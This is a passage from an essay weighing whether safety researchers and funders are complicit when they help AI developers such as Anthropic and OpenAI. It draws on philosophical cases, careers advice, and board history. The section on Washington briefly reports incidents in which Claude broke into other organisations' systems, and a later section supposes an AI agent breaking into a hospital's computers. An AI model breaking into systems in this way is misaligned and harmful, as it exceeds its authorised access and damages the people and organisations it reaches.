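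Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of work on AI risk, and its executive director joined OpenAI's board. A young researcher worried about AI risk could reasonably have taken this as a recommendation to work at OpenAI. But Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were already working there when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so it cannot have drawn them. The commenter also thought that most of the others would have joined anyway. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who joined after March 2017 about their reasons, and their memories would now be unreliable after years of controversy over the grant.

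Open Philanthropy also hoped to gain credibility from the relationship, and expected leading AI groups to help make AI risk a respectable subject. The grant may therefore have led people who feared AI to think better of OpenAI, and led people who built AI to take those fears more seriously. Anyone who blames Open Philanthropy for the first effect should also credit it for the second.

### Job listings at 80,000 Hours

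The careers charity 80,000 Hours gave developers more direct help with recruiting. Its job board included posts at OpenAI and Anthropic among those it had "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. A critic complained to its staff that some of these jobs had little to do with safety, such as looking after OpenAI's office computers and prototyping products for Anthropic. The listings repeated Anthropic's flattering description of itself and did not warn readers that either developer might be speeding up a dangerous race. The critic guessed that more than half of the readers would not know this.

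80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Nine months after complaining, the critic found little else had changed. But by July 2024, the charity had lost confidence in OpenAI and was listing only its direct safety and security jobs. The head of the job board said the charity did not mean its listings as endorsements of the employers.

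Another critic compared working for an AI developer to joining the atomic bomb project after a physicist had found a 10% chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. A writer at 80,000 Hours replied that a careful, leading AI project might greatly reduce the risk of human extinction, but might also be one of the world's most harmful organisations. The charity had also published anonymous advice, some of it very sceptical of capabilities work. Together, these pieces gave a fair account of the dispute, but people browsing the job board could go straight to a developer's application page without seeing any of them.

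The case against 80,000 Hours is in one respect stronger than the case against Open Philanthropy, because the charity deliberately tried to influence where people worked and invited the trust of readers who came to it for advice. But neither the charity nor its critics gave figures in these exchanges for how many readers took the listed jobs, or how many of them would have worked for a developer anyway.

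### Safety organisations that need developers

Organisations that study AI safety often need developers' cooperation. METR, for example, could review Anthropic's internal risk report only because Anthropic let it, yet it published sharp criticism of the report. So a group can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it. We can't infer from this case how often other groups soften their criticism, because outsiders don't see what they leave out before publishing.

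Money may create a stronger temptation. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and many of its employees plan to donate too. Much of this money hasn't been given yet, so charities have reason to stay on good terms with the donors now. Some effective altruists worry that donors from Anthropic will overwhelmingly favour technical research and neglect political campaigns. One warned against letting a single company's ideas about how to make AI safe become the whole field's. Even if every donor were fair, groups that shared the company's outlook would tend to grow faster than groups that wanted to close it down.

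### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In the introduction, they explain that they singled out Anthropic, even though its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, because they believe that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

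The statement's signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that such systems could concentrate power and escape human control. They say it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject what they call its reckless attempt to gather power in the name of the greater good.

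The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center described itself as having joined a coalition, but in its newsletter six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, wrote that the center had led the effort. As Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the center made three specific charges:

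- Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* ("Just in time for the stock market launch") that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. More than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The heads of several safety organisations also signed, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christopher Kutz and Jeff McMahan, philosophers who have written about responsibility for harm, signed too.

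Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, signed for different reasons. Dellinger (2026) writes in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Verdon worries less about lax safety than about Anthropic forcing safety rules on everyone else. Dellinger thinks the wording is vague enough for almost anyone to accept. But Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly available AI models, found it too strong to sign, although he agrees that Anthropic seeks power.

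The signers were also using their reputations to influence people who could not judge the matter themselves. A Fields Medal is no evidence that its holder knows how Anthropic tests its models. The number and variety of signers show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the three charges need separate evidence. At least one, the change to Anthropic's safety commitments, is on the public record.

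Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply. Ten days later its spokesperson repeated to Nolan that the company wanted developers to compete on safety, and said it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Its defence in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, had been more specific. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company claimed some of the industry's strongest safeguards and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Those tests might make Anthropic safer than its rivals, but they do not address the complaint that it is racing to build something it considers dangerous.

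### Did safety groups stay silent out of fear?

Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, wrote on X that many AI safety groups had privately told the organisers they agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign because they might lose relationships or future funding. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

The claim comes from a post by Hendrycks, which Dellinger quotes. Hendrycks did not name the groups or say how many there were beyond "numerous". He was in a good position to know, because groups that declined would have given their reasons to the organisers, and he had good reason to protect their names. But he also had an interest in explaining why some organisations were missing from his list, and a group that disliked the statement might have blamed its funders to be polite. An anonymous survey of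 safety organisations could test the claim.

If Hendrycks is right, the silent groups mostly tolerated what they believed to be wrong, which is less serious than endorsing it. A small charity that fears closure also has a better excuse for staying silent than a rich one. Their silence matters more if lawmakers expect warnings from them. A group that says nothing about Anthropic while accepting money from its staff may leave the impression that it has looked closely and found nothing to worry about.

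### Does safety branding work?

The evidence is best for recruits and early investors. Most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both say they invested because of safety. But many of those employees already knew the founders or shared their worries, so they may not have needed an outside expert to vouch for the company. People on one forum disagree about whether Anthropic encouraged its early supporters to expect more restraint than it promised, or the supporters believed what they wanted to.

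Later investors' motives are harder to judge. At the stock market listing, Daniela Amodei told the audience that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture, according to Nolan. This suggests that the company still values its reputation for safety. But Anthropic also warned of catastrophe in its prospectus, and investors bought a record amount of shares. They may have cared much more about growth. We can learn little from the sale about the effect of the MisAnthropic Statement, since many buyers had probably placed their orders before it appeared.

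Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" as marketing and began to drop it when it no longer served the company's interests. Daniela Amodei's speech suggests that the company has not dropped the image entirely. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the broader theory that companies exaggerate the danger of AI for profit. Many AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander makes a good case that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still attract recruits, perhaps more effectively than cynical ones.

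Anthropic's safety reputation has had mixed results in Washington. 404 Media reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. The Next Web notes that the Pentagon signed deals with competitors that accepted fewer restrictions on how it could use their models. In August 2026, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Dario Amodei about the incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In a second letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), he called the company's answers insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs he had requested.

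The officials in these examples resisted Anthropic, and officials who trust it have less reason to write angry letters. Anthropic does try to shape the law. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic wrote, which would have overridden much state law. It isn't clear whether lawmakers listen to such proposals because of Anthropic's safety reputation or because it is a trillion-dollar company.

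### Safe, or only safer than its rivals?

An expert who joins a developer may give people accurate information about how careful that developer is. Some companies are more careful than others, and outsiders benefit from knowing which ones informed people trust. If her reputation draws a talented engineer away from a reckless company, she may have made everyone safer.

But people can mistake a favorable comparison for a judgment that a company is safe. As Mowshowitz writes of Anthropic, a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". An expert might truthfully tell an engineer who has already decided to work for some developer that Anthropic is the safest choice. The company might then quote her to a lawmaker who is deciding whether to regulate all developers and needs to know whether any of them is safe enough.

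Experts disagree about how AI companies compare. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed", though he did not say how many. A company could be both the most careful and the most dangerous if it were far enough ahead of its competitors.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to backing supposedly good companies at all. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) responds to Scott Alexander, who would like a worldwide pause but also wants to keep open what he calls "plan C". Under this plan, companies that care about alignment would build as large a lead as possible and then use it to make their AI safe before more reckless rivals caught up. Buterin argues that the plan is in practice the same as a nationalist call to win the race, because both rest on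 the belief that "we are the good guys". He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. If all experts vouched for whichever developer shared their values, every developer could find experts to vouch for it, and the public would be no better informed.

Buterin's test is less damaging to experts who publish why they trust a developer. If they all compared developers' safety records by the same standards and acknowledged the failings of the developers they favoured, the public would learn something even when the experts disagreed.

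### Can a disclaimer cancel an endorsement?

An expert who helps a developer can still publish her objections to it. Joe Carlsmith did so when he joined Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks have warned about extinction while working there. Nobody could fairly accuse the three of pretending that AI is safe, and their warnings largely answer the complaint that they are endorsing a wrong.

The causal complaint is harder to answer. Far more people will hear that a well-known critic of AI companies has joined Anthropic than will read his long essay about it. Those who read it may admire Anthropic for hiring someone so candid, and trust it more than if he had kept quiet. A sincere disclaimer can therefore still help the company recruit. Researchers could measure this by showing job seekers the news of an expert's appointment, with and without her objections, and asking whether they would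 apply.

An expert also has limited control over what the company says about the expert's views. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) recounts a television interview in which Amodei was asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. He could do so because he had left and was willing to speak, but some former employees may not have felt as free. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic had put concealed clauses against criticising the company into severance agreements, and backed off only after OpenAI was publicly criticised for a similar practice.

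A disclaimer works best when people see it just before they rely on the expert. A warning beside each job on the 80,000 Hours board would have reached more applicants than an article elsewhere on its website. Similarly, a researcher whose name appears in a developer's recruitment material could insist that her main objection appear there too. A refusal would give her some evidence of why the company wanted to use her name.

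### Scrutiny without praise

If every safety expert refused all contact with developers, the public might know less about the danger. An expert who cuts all ties to avoid lending a company credibility may also lose her best chance of discovering that the company doesn't deserve it. METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal risk report because Anthropic cooperated with them, while Casar did not get the logs he requested, even though he is a member of Congress.

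An expert needs access to scrutinize an AI company, but she does not need to praise it, accept its shares or let it choose what she publishes. She can agree on terms in advance, disclose who pays her and report when the company withholds something. She will still lend it some credibility, since a company that invites evaluators in looks more trustworthy than one that turns them away. That trust is deserved if the evaluators are free to publish bad news. If they aren't, and they let the public think they are, they become more like someone who has seen the rot in a house and tells buyers that the seller is honest.

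## Can taking part be justified by the good done from inside?

Outside evaluators can test Claude, but only people at Anthropic decide what its character should be. Joe Carlsmith joined the company to help with that decision. His essay announcing the move is the fullest public case for a safety-motivated person joining a developer, although he concedes much of what critics say.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

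Carlsmith took the job even though he puts the risk in the double digits and believes no private company should be able to impose it. He thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence with present knowledge is that someone else might build it anyway, and that better medicine and economic growth are not enough.

He nonetheless thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison can mislead if it ignores what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business.

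His decision does not depend on this verdict, because he thinks it can be right to work even at a harmful company. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

His own job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He has some sympathy with the objection that better instructions will not help much because the main danger comes from AI that disobeys them. But he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe by doing what it was told, much as King Midas suffered when his wish was granted, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may be blurred. After years of writing about AI developers from a distance, he also wanted to see how one works.

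### Three tests for a job at a harmful company

In a footnote, Carlsmith sets out three ways to judge a job at an institution that does more harm than good. One can look at the job's consequences, ask whether it is permissible even if its consequences are good, or ask what policy one would want all similar people to follow.

On consequences, he says a new employee should start by assuming she will strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If it does harm, she probably will too, unless her own work pushes the other way. Suppose a developer with 5,000 staff raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 0.0002 points per employee. A researcher who adds the average amount, but whose safety work lowers the chance by 0.001 points, does five times as much good as harm. But not everyone can be an exception. If all the employees' effects add up to one point and some employees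 lower the risk, others must raise it by more than the average. So anyone who thinks she is an exception needs a reason that most of her colleagues lack.

Carlsmith offers little argument about whether taking part is permissible. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, such as the Anthropic researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are right to work where they do. This intuition is weak evidence, because people tend to think well of their acquaintances' choices, especially when they are about to make the same choice themselves.

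The question about policy comes from decision theories like the one that led Jaan Tallinn to concede that criticism of his investments was fair. Carlsmith uses this idea to explain why Anthropic need not shut down alone, because some of its rivals would continue whatever anyone else did, and so Anthropic is not in effect choosing for them. But safety researchers resemble one another much more than AI companies do. If they all followed him to Anthropic, the company would gain a lot of talent, leaving fewer people to check its work. Carlsmith calls this concentration of talent a real concern and accepts that he is adding to it.

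One reader found the essay a good argument for refusing the job, and complained that Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious option. If the company might be doing harm, he could have worked against it as a lobbyist, a diplomat or a public advocate for a treaty to restrain Anthropic and its rivals. Another reader thought Carlsmith had seen the same considerations and weighed them differently.

Carlsmith discusses efforts to restrain AI from outside. He argues that the world also needs safety research, since a pause would mostly serve to give that research more time, and that a developer's staff can promote restraint by publishing credible evidence of danger. But he declines to explain how he compared the Anthropic job with other work he could have done, so readers can't tell whether he chose the best option or only a defensible one.

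### George the chemist

A job might have good consequences and still be wrong for the person who takes it. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but points out that the research will go on without George and that the next candidate, who has no scruples, would pursue it with more zeal.

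George is in much the same position as the weapons scientist in Jonathan Glover's essay. Glover looked for side effects that might make refusing better, but Williams thinks this misses what is troubling about the case. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains that, for Williams, people have projects and commitments, such as caring for their own children, which differ from a general wish for good outcomes. Opposing these weapons is one of George's commitments, but a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would have him drop it as soon as other people's plans made that useful. Williams thinks this attacks George's integrity, because it treats him as a channel for other people's projects and gives his own no special weight.

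In Williams's other example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the twentieth himself. If he refuses, a man named Pedro will shoot them all. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but denies that this is obvious. Integrity seems to count for less when people are certain to die within minutes. Taking a job at an AI developer falls somewhere between the two cases, since the stakes are far larger than Jim's but nobody knows whether one more employee will save anyone.

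Carlsmith's commitments also differ from George's. He objects to building advanced AI now, and he writes that part of him feels "this is not something that we are ready to do". But he does not oppose the technology as such, and he thinks humanity will eventually need it, or something equally capable, to achieve most of its potential. Working on Claude's character may still express his main commitment, which is to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. An engineer who thinks the race is wrong but speeds it up because the next candidate would be keener is much closer to George. Unlike a safety researcher, who does good by succeeding at her job, this engineer does good only by being less productive than her replacement.

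Williams gives George a strong reason to refuse the job, but less clearly gives anyone else a reason to condemn George for accepting it. The people the weapons might kill will care more about what the laboratory produces than about George's integrity.

### Danger as a side effect

Catholic theologians developed the doctrine of double effect to explain when a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect. Many secular philosophers accept some form of it. A common version has four conditions:

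1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person aims at the good effect and not at the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which she achieves the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

A pilot may be justified in bombing an arms factory even though he foresees that some nearby civilians will die. He would not be justified in killing the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender, because that plan works only if they die.

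A discussion published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) applies this reasoning to someone who practises corporate law in order to give her earnings to charity. She foresees any harm she does but does not want it, as with the deaths near the factory. The good she does must still be much larger than the harm, since it does not seem right to cause the deaths of 100 civilians, even as a side effect, to save 101 others.

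An alignment researcher can usually meet the second and third conditions. Her work may help her company sell a more powerful model, but the sales are not what makes the model safer. Someone who leaves a fault unrepaired so that an accident will frighten the public fails the third condition, because the plan works only if people are harmed.

A capabilities researcher is harder to judge if she wants to keep Anthropic ahead so that it can influence its rivals. Her progress is a means to that influence, but the danger the models pose is not, because her plan would work even better if they were harmless. Critics can reply that building a powerful system nobody understands is the same act as creating the danger, so she cannot intend one without intending the other. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to separate an intended act from its closest effects.

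The doctrine also leaves the main disagreements unsettled. Someone who thinks helping to impose a risk of extinction is wrong in itself will say the job fails the first condition, and someone who thinks the job's benefits only slightly exceed its harms should say it fails the fourth.

The civilians killed by bombing a factory are usually not the people the raid saves, whereas extinction threatens the same people a safety researcher might protect. If her work lowers the overall chance of catastrophe, almost everyone is safer, even if part of it also speeds up her company, so hardly anyone can complain that she sacrificed them for others. This seems the best available argument that a job like Carlsmith's is permissible. But it works only if she is right that the risk falls, and it does not cover smaller harms that affect only some people, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

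### Aid to the Rwandan camps

Lepora and Goodin offer another defense of taking part. They hold that a complicit act can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do overall. Their book opens with a case from Lepora's experience as a doctor. After a health talk in a country at war, a soldier asked her whether he should use a condom when he raped someone. She told him to use one, and then wondered whether this made her complicit in the rape. She could not stop him, but her answer might spare the victim a disease.

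The longest example in *On complicity and compromise* concerns the camps that took in refugees from Rwanda in 1994. More than two million people fled during and after the genocide, many of them to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Soldiers and militias who had carried out the genocide ran the camps. They used the refugees as human shields, recruited and trained fighters among them, killed opponents and diverted aid. Aid agencies could reach the refugees only by working through them. The United Nations refugee agency had the camp leaders draw up the lists of who should receive food, and let them choose the 300 people it hired to improve security.

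Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were complicit in the abuse of the refugees, because they knew or should have known that their help strengthened the abusers. A nurse told a journalist that she closed her eyes and treated people, but the agencies as organisations could see what was going on. Even so, Lepora and Goodin think the agencies were right to provide medical help when cholera swept through the 850,000 refugees at Goma in July 1994. Every option, including leaving, was wrong in some way, so the agencies had to choose by the consequences. The same reasoning would require them to refuse if the help they gave the killers outweighed the good they did for the refugees.

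Carlsmith could describe his own choice in the same terms, but the agencies had a stronger case. Cholera patients were dying in front of them, and doctors knew how to treat the disease. Nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. The agencies also did not work for the militias, whereas a developer pays its safety researchers and can reassign them.

The reason for helping at Goma was also temporary. Once the epidemic was over, an agency had to ask again whether it should stay. An employee who joins a developer because of an emergency should likewise know what would count as the end of that emergency. Lepora and Goodin add that the most damaging decision came at the start, when the organisers of the camps failed to keep the militias out. Doctors and food workers who came later could not undo it. A developer's founders and first funders may have a similar chance to set limits that later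 employees will find very hard to add.

The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* notes that some readers will find this approach too permissive or too focused on consequences. In *'He who helps the guilty, shares the crime'?*, Buth and colleagues have the opposite worry, that fear of complicity can lead aid workers into "moral narcissism", in which they care more about staying blameless than about the people they could help. Critics answered that ignoring complicity can be narcissistic too, because an organisation may be so sure of its good intentions that it stops looking at what it does.

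People who disagree about complicity often disagree about the facts first. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance* observes that they tend to have different ideas of what the options were and what would have happened if nobody had acted. Carlsmith and the reader who wanted him to campaign for a treaty agree that the danger is grave, but they too differ on whether such a campaign could succeed and what Anthropic would do without people like him.

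### How much good is enough?

*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advises against almost any job that directly causes serious harm, even if it seems to do more good overall. Such a job may violate people's rights. It can also damage the employee's character and reputation, and encourage people without her good intentions to take similar jobs. She is probably too optimistic about the benefits as well, since plans that look exceptionally good often look that way partly because of errors in their favour. She should be especially suspicious if the plan also brings her money or status. And she can often find a harmless job that is almost as useful.

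80,000 Hours allows exceptions. Its impression is that many philosophers would accept a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large. More consequentialist thinkers might accept 10 times, and stricter ones might demand more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. When the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, 80,000 Hours suggests also asking whether the harm is a means to the good, whether people are harmed without their consent, whether anyone is exploited, and whether the arrangement is unjust. Any of these is usually a reason to refuse.

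The charity 80,000 Hours uses the example of a financier who earns $200,000 a year and donates $50,000 to a charity that prevents malaria. It estimates the harm from an average finance job at up to about $70,000 a year and the value of the donation at about $4 million, so the good is over 50 times the harm. Because this is less than 100 times, it also considers how she earns the money. It finds it acceptable to beat rich investors who know the risks, but not to sell people mortgages without making clear that they may be unable to afford them.

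By this procedure, jobs that mainly make an AI developer stronger look hard to justify. Nobody has asked the public to consent, and Carlsmith's view that Anthropic is probably good on balance falls far short of a ratio of 100 to 1. A job that mainly reduces the danger is easier to justify, because it may not be seriously harmful. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes roughly the same distinction. It describes some safety, security and policy jobs as possibly among the most useful anywhere, but advises readers to avoid most others, including sales, marketing and research on more powerful models, unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders.

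Both 80,000 Hours and Lepora and Goodin use Oskar Schindler as their standard example of an exception. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to protect about 1,200 Jewish workers, while deliberately producing less than he could. He needed the factories to stay open, but not to make munitions well. By contrast, many of the benefits Carlsmith expects from Anthropic depend on its being a leading developer, so it has to build AI well to provide them.

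### Should people who work for developers be shunned?

Others think that judging jobs one by one is too lenient on the industry. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) that public condemnation could restrain AI. He later called for moral stigma even against people who do safety work at the companies. They could escape it by leaving, telling the public what they had seen and joining the campaign against superintelligence.

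Miller thinks people will not believe that an industry endangers all their children if those warning them stay friendly with the people responsible. He also thinks regulation depends on moral condemnation, because police and officials will not enforce a ban they don't believe in. He points to the campaigns against slavery and landmines, which made both shameful as well as illegal.

A researcher who works on capabilities at Anthropic replied that joining an AI developer requires less of a moral failure than joining a tobacco company, even if it could have much worse effects. Miller answered that tobacco kills about eight million people a year and superintelligence could kill eight billion. By his figures, an AI industry with a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone would be as deadly, on average, as tobacco. He thought AI workers felt superior only because society had stigmatised tobacco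 for decades and had not yet begun to stigmatise AI.

The researcher objected that we should not judge people's characters by deaths they do not expect to cause. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it does less to show that the work is permissible. The researcher believed their own work reduced the danger, but put the chance that it was a terrible mistake at around 25%. A one-in-four chance of doing immense harm is justified only if the benefit in the other three cases is very large.

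The tobacco comparison is imperfect in other ways. AI is worse in that it could kill people who never use it, whereas most smokers have some choice about the risk they take. But cigarettes offer nothing comparable to the medical advances that AI might bring, and nobody joins a tobacco company to stop a rival from killing more people. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that tobacco companies defended themselves by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, while AI companies advertise possible future dangers. People who work at AI companies therefore have less excuse for ignorance, although the public has also had a warning that smokers did not get.

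The writer Cal Newport thinks a company's warnings about the dangers of AI make it worse for the company to carry on. He argues in *Dear AI Companies* that companies that believe their products could destroy humanity must stop at once and use all their resources to stop their competitors. Carlsmith shares the fear but is not convinced that Anthropic should stop alone.

Shaming people might also fail as a tactic. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that Miller's proposal, and a comparison with Nazis in the discussion of it, did not make them want to talk to people who held such views. One participant compared the plan to calling meat-eaters murderers, which seldom wins them over. Another replied that most people eat meat but very few build AI, so condemning AI developers does not accuse the public of anything. In *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, a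 reader of one of Miller's essays thought stigma might be sensible but warned that Miller had described AI in such partisan terms that his political opponents might start to support it.

Several participants wanted to condemn the work without calling the workers evil, which would be fairer to people who have made an honest mistake. Critics could also direct the stigma at jobs that make models more powerful. If they shun Hubinger as much as a colleague who has never worried about safety, they give safety-minded staff no reason to choose less harmful work within the company. They also lose contact with the insiders most likely to tell them when something has gone wrong.

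### Questions to ask about a job or a grant

Someone who distrusts every developer and someone who admires Anthropic could still ask the same questions about a particular job or grant.

Funders and researchers could start with what the role does. An applicant should be able to say what her work would make safer, what it might speed up, and what would happen if her manager moved her to other work. The charity 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try other roles instead. Carlsmith's job meets this test fairly well because it concerns how Claude behaves, not how powerful it is. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant meets it less well because OpenAI could spend the money on anything.

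The applicant should then compare the job with the best alternative she could realistically get. There are more alternatives than there used to be. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, universities, think tanks and independent evaluators such as METR. She should also consider campaigning against the developer, even if she rejects it. A funder should compare the grant with spending the same money on researchers who do not depend on any developer.

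Freedom to speak matters because the public learns much of what it knows about developers from their staff. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he agreed that the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can write about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he could not write as much as he wanted. Less prominent employees may find it harder to get such terms. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Insurance Business' *Experts warn of 'human extinction' if risks of AI ignored* reports on an open letter in which AI company employees asked for an end to such agreements where they concern risk. The employees explained that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worry about are legal.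 Funders need the same freedom, including the right to publish an unfavourable review of a grant.

A contributor should also decide in advance what would make her stop. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would, but he names no event in his essay that would show the time had come. Holden Karnofsky said in an interview that, if he ran an AI company, he would halt development when a model could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping was likely to persuade others to act. This leaves a great deal to judgement under pressure. Three months after Carlsmith joined Anthropic, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. An employee who had written down that she would resign if this happened would have had to resign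 or explain why she had changed her mind. A funder can get a similar safeguard by paying in instalments and publishing the conditions for each one.

Finally, both sides could ask whether the contributor will lose money if the company slows down. One Anthropic employee with shares said they had pushed for commercially costly measures without noticing themselves think about the effect on their own wealth. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee had legally pledged half of the shares to charity, but a pledge does not completely remove the conflict, because someone who wants to donate a lot still wants the share price to rise. An employee who judges whether models are safe could ask for cash instead of shares, or sell her shares as soon as the rules allow and keep the money out of AI. But if the company paid safety staff less for choosing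 cash, some might move to capabilities jobs.

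## Did influence from inside change what developers did?

Joe Carlsmith's case for working at Anthropic depends partly on the factual claim that worried people inside a developer can change what it does. Open Philanthropy relied on the same claim when it funded OpenAI. Insiders at both companies have since won promises and some changes, but several promises did not last. It is also hard to tell which changes the companies would have made anyway.

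### Karnofsky's four years on OpenAI's board

Dustin Moskovitz later said that Holden Karnofsky, as a director of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed, and that he did not know how much he could legally make public.

OpenAI did several things in those years that Karnofsky would presumably have welcomed. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over concerns about misuse. When it created a profit-making arm that year, the nonprofit's board kept legal control. But there is no public record of Karnofsky proposing any of these, and Dario Amodei and other worried staff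 could have pushed for them without him.

Karnofsky had been a director of OpenAI for more than three years when Amodei and his colleagues left over safety at the end of 2020. He may have made OpenAI more careful, but not careful enough to keep the employees who shared his worries.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over the four years.

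The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because the 20% was a share of a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the entire pledge would be less than 1% of what the company had three years later.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving even that 20%. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) compares his words with later resignations. Sutskever left the same week as Leike, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

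Sutskever and Leike can probably take credit for the pledge, and for the team's published research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. But OpenAI set no yearly minimum and did not ask anyone outside the company to check what the team received. It could also say that it had not broken the pledge, because the four years had not ended.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer website Quora. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

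Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or its main investor. Employees had a financial reason to want him back, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Many also admired him or feared the company would collapse, and the board had told them very little about why it fired him.

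It is unclear how much we can learn about safety from the crisis. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If Toner is right, though, the directors could not oversee safety properly because they could not rely on what Altman told them. In either case, safety-motivated directors used the strongest power they had, which they held partly because of the board seat that was once Karnofsky's. They lacked the support they needed to use it effectively, and they ended up with less influence than before.

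### OpenAI's departures in 2024

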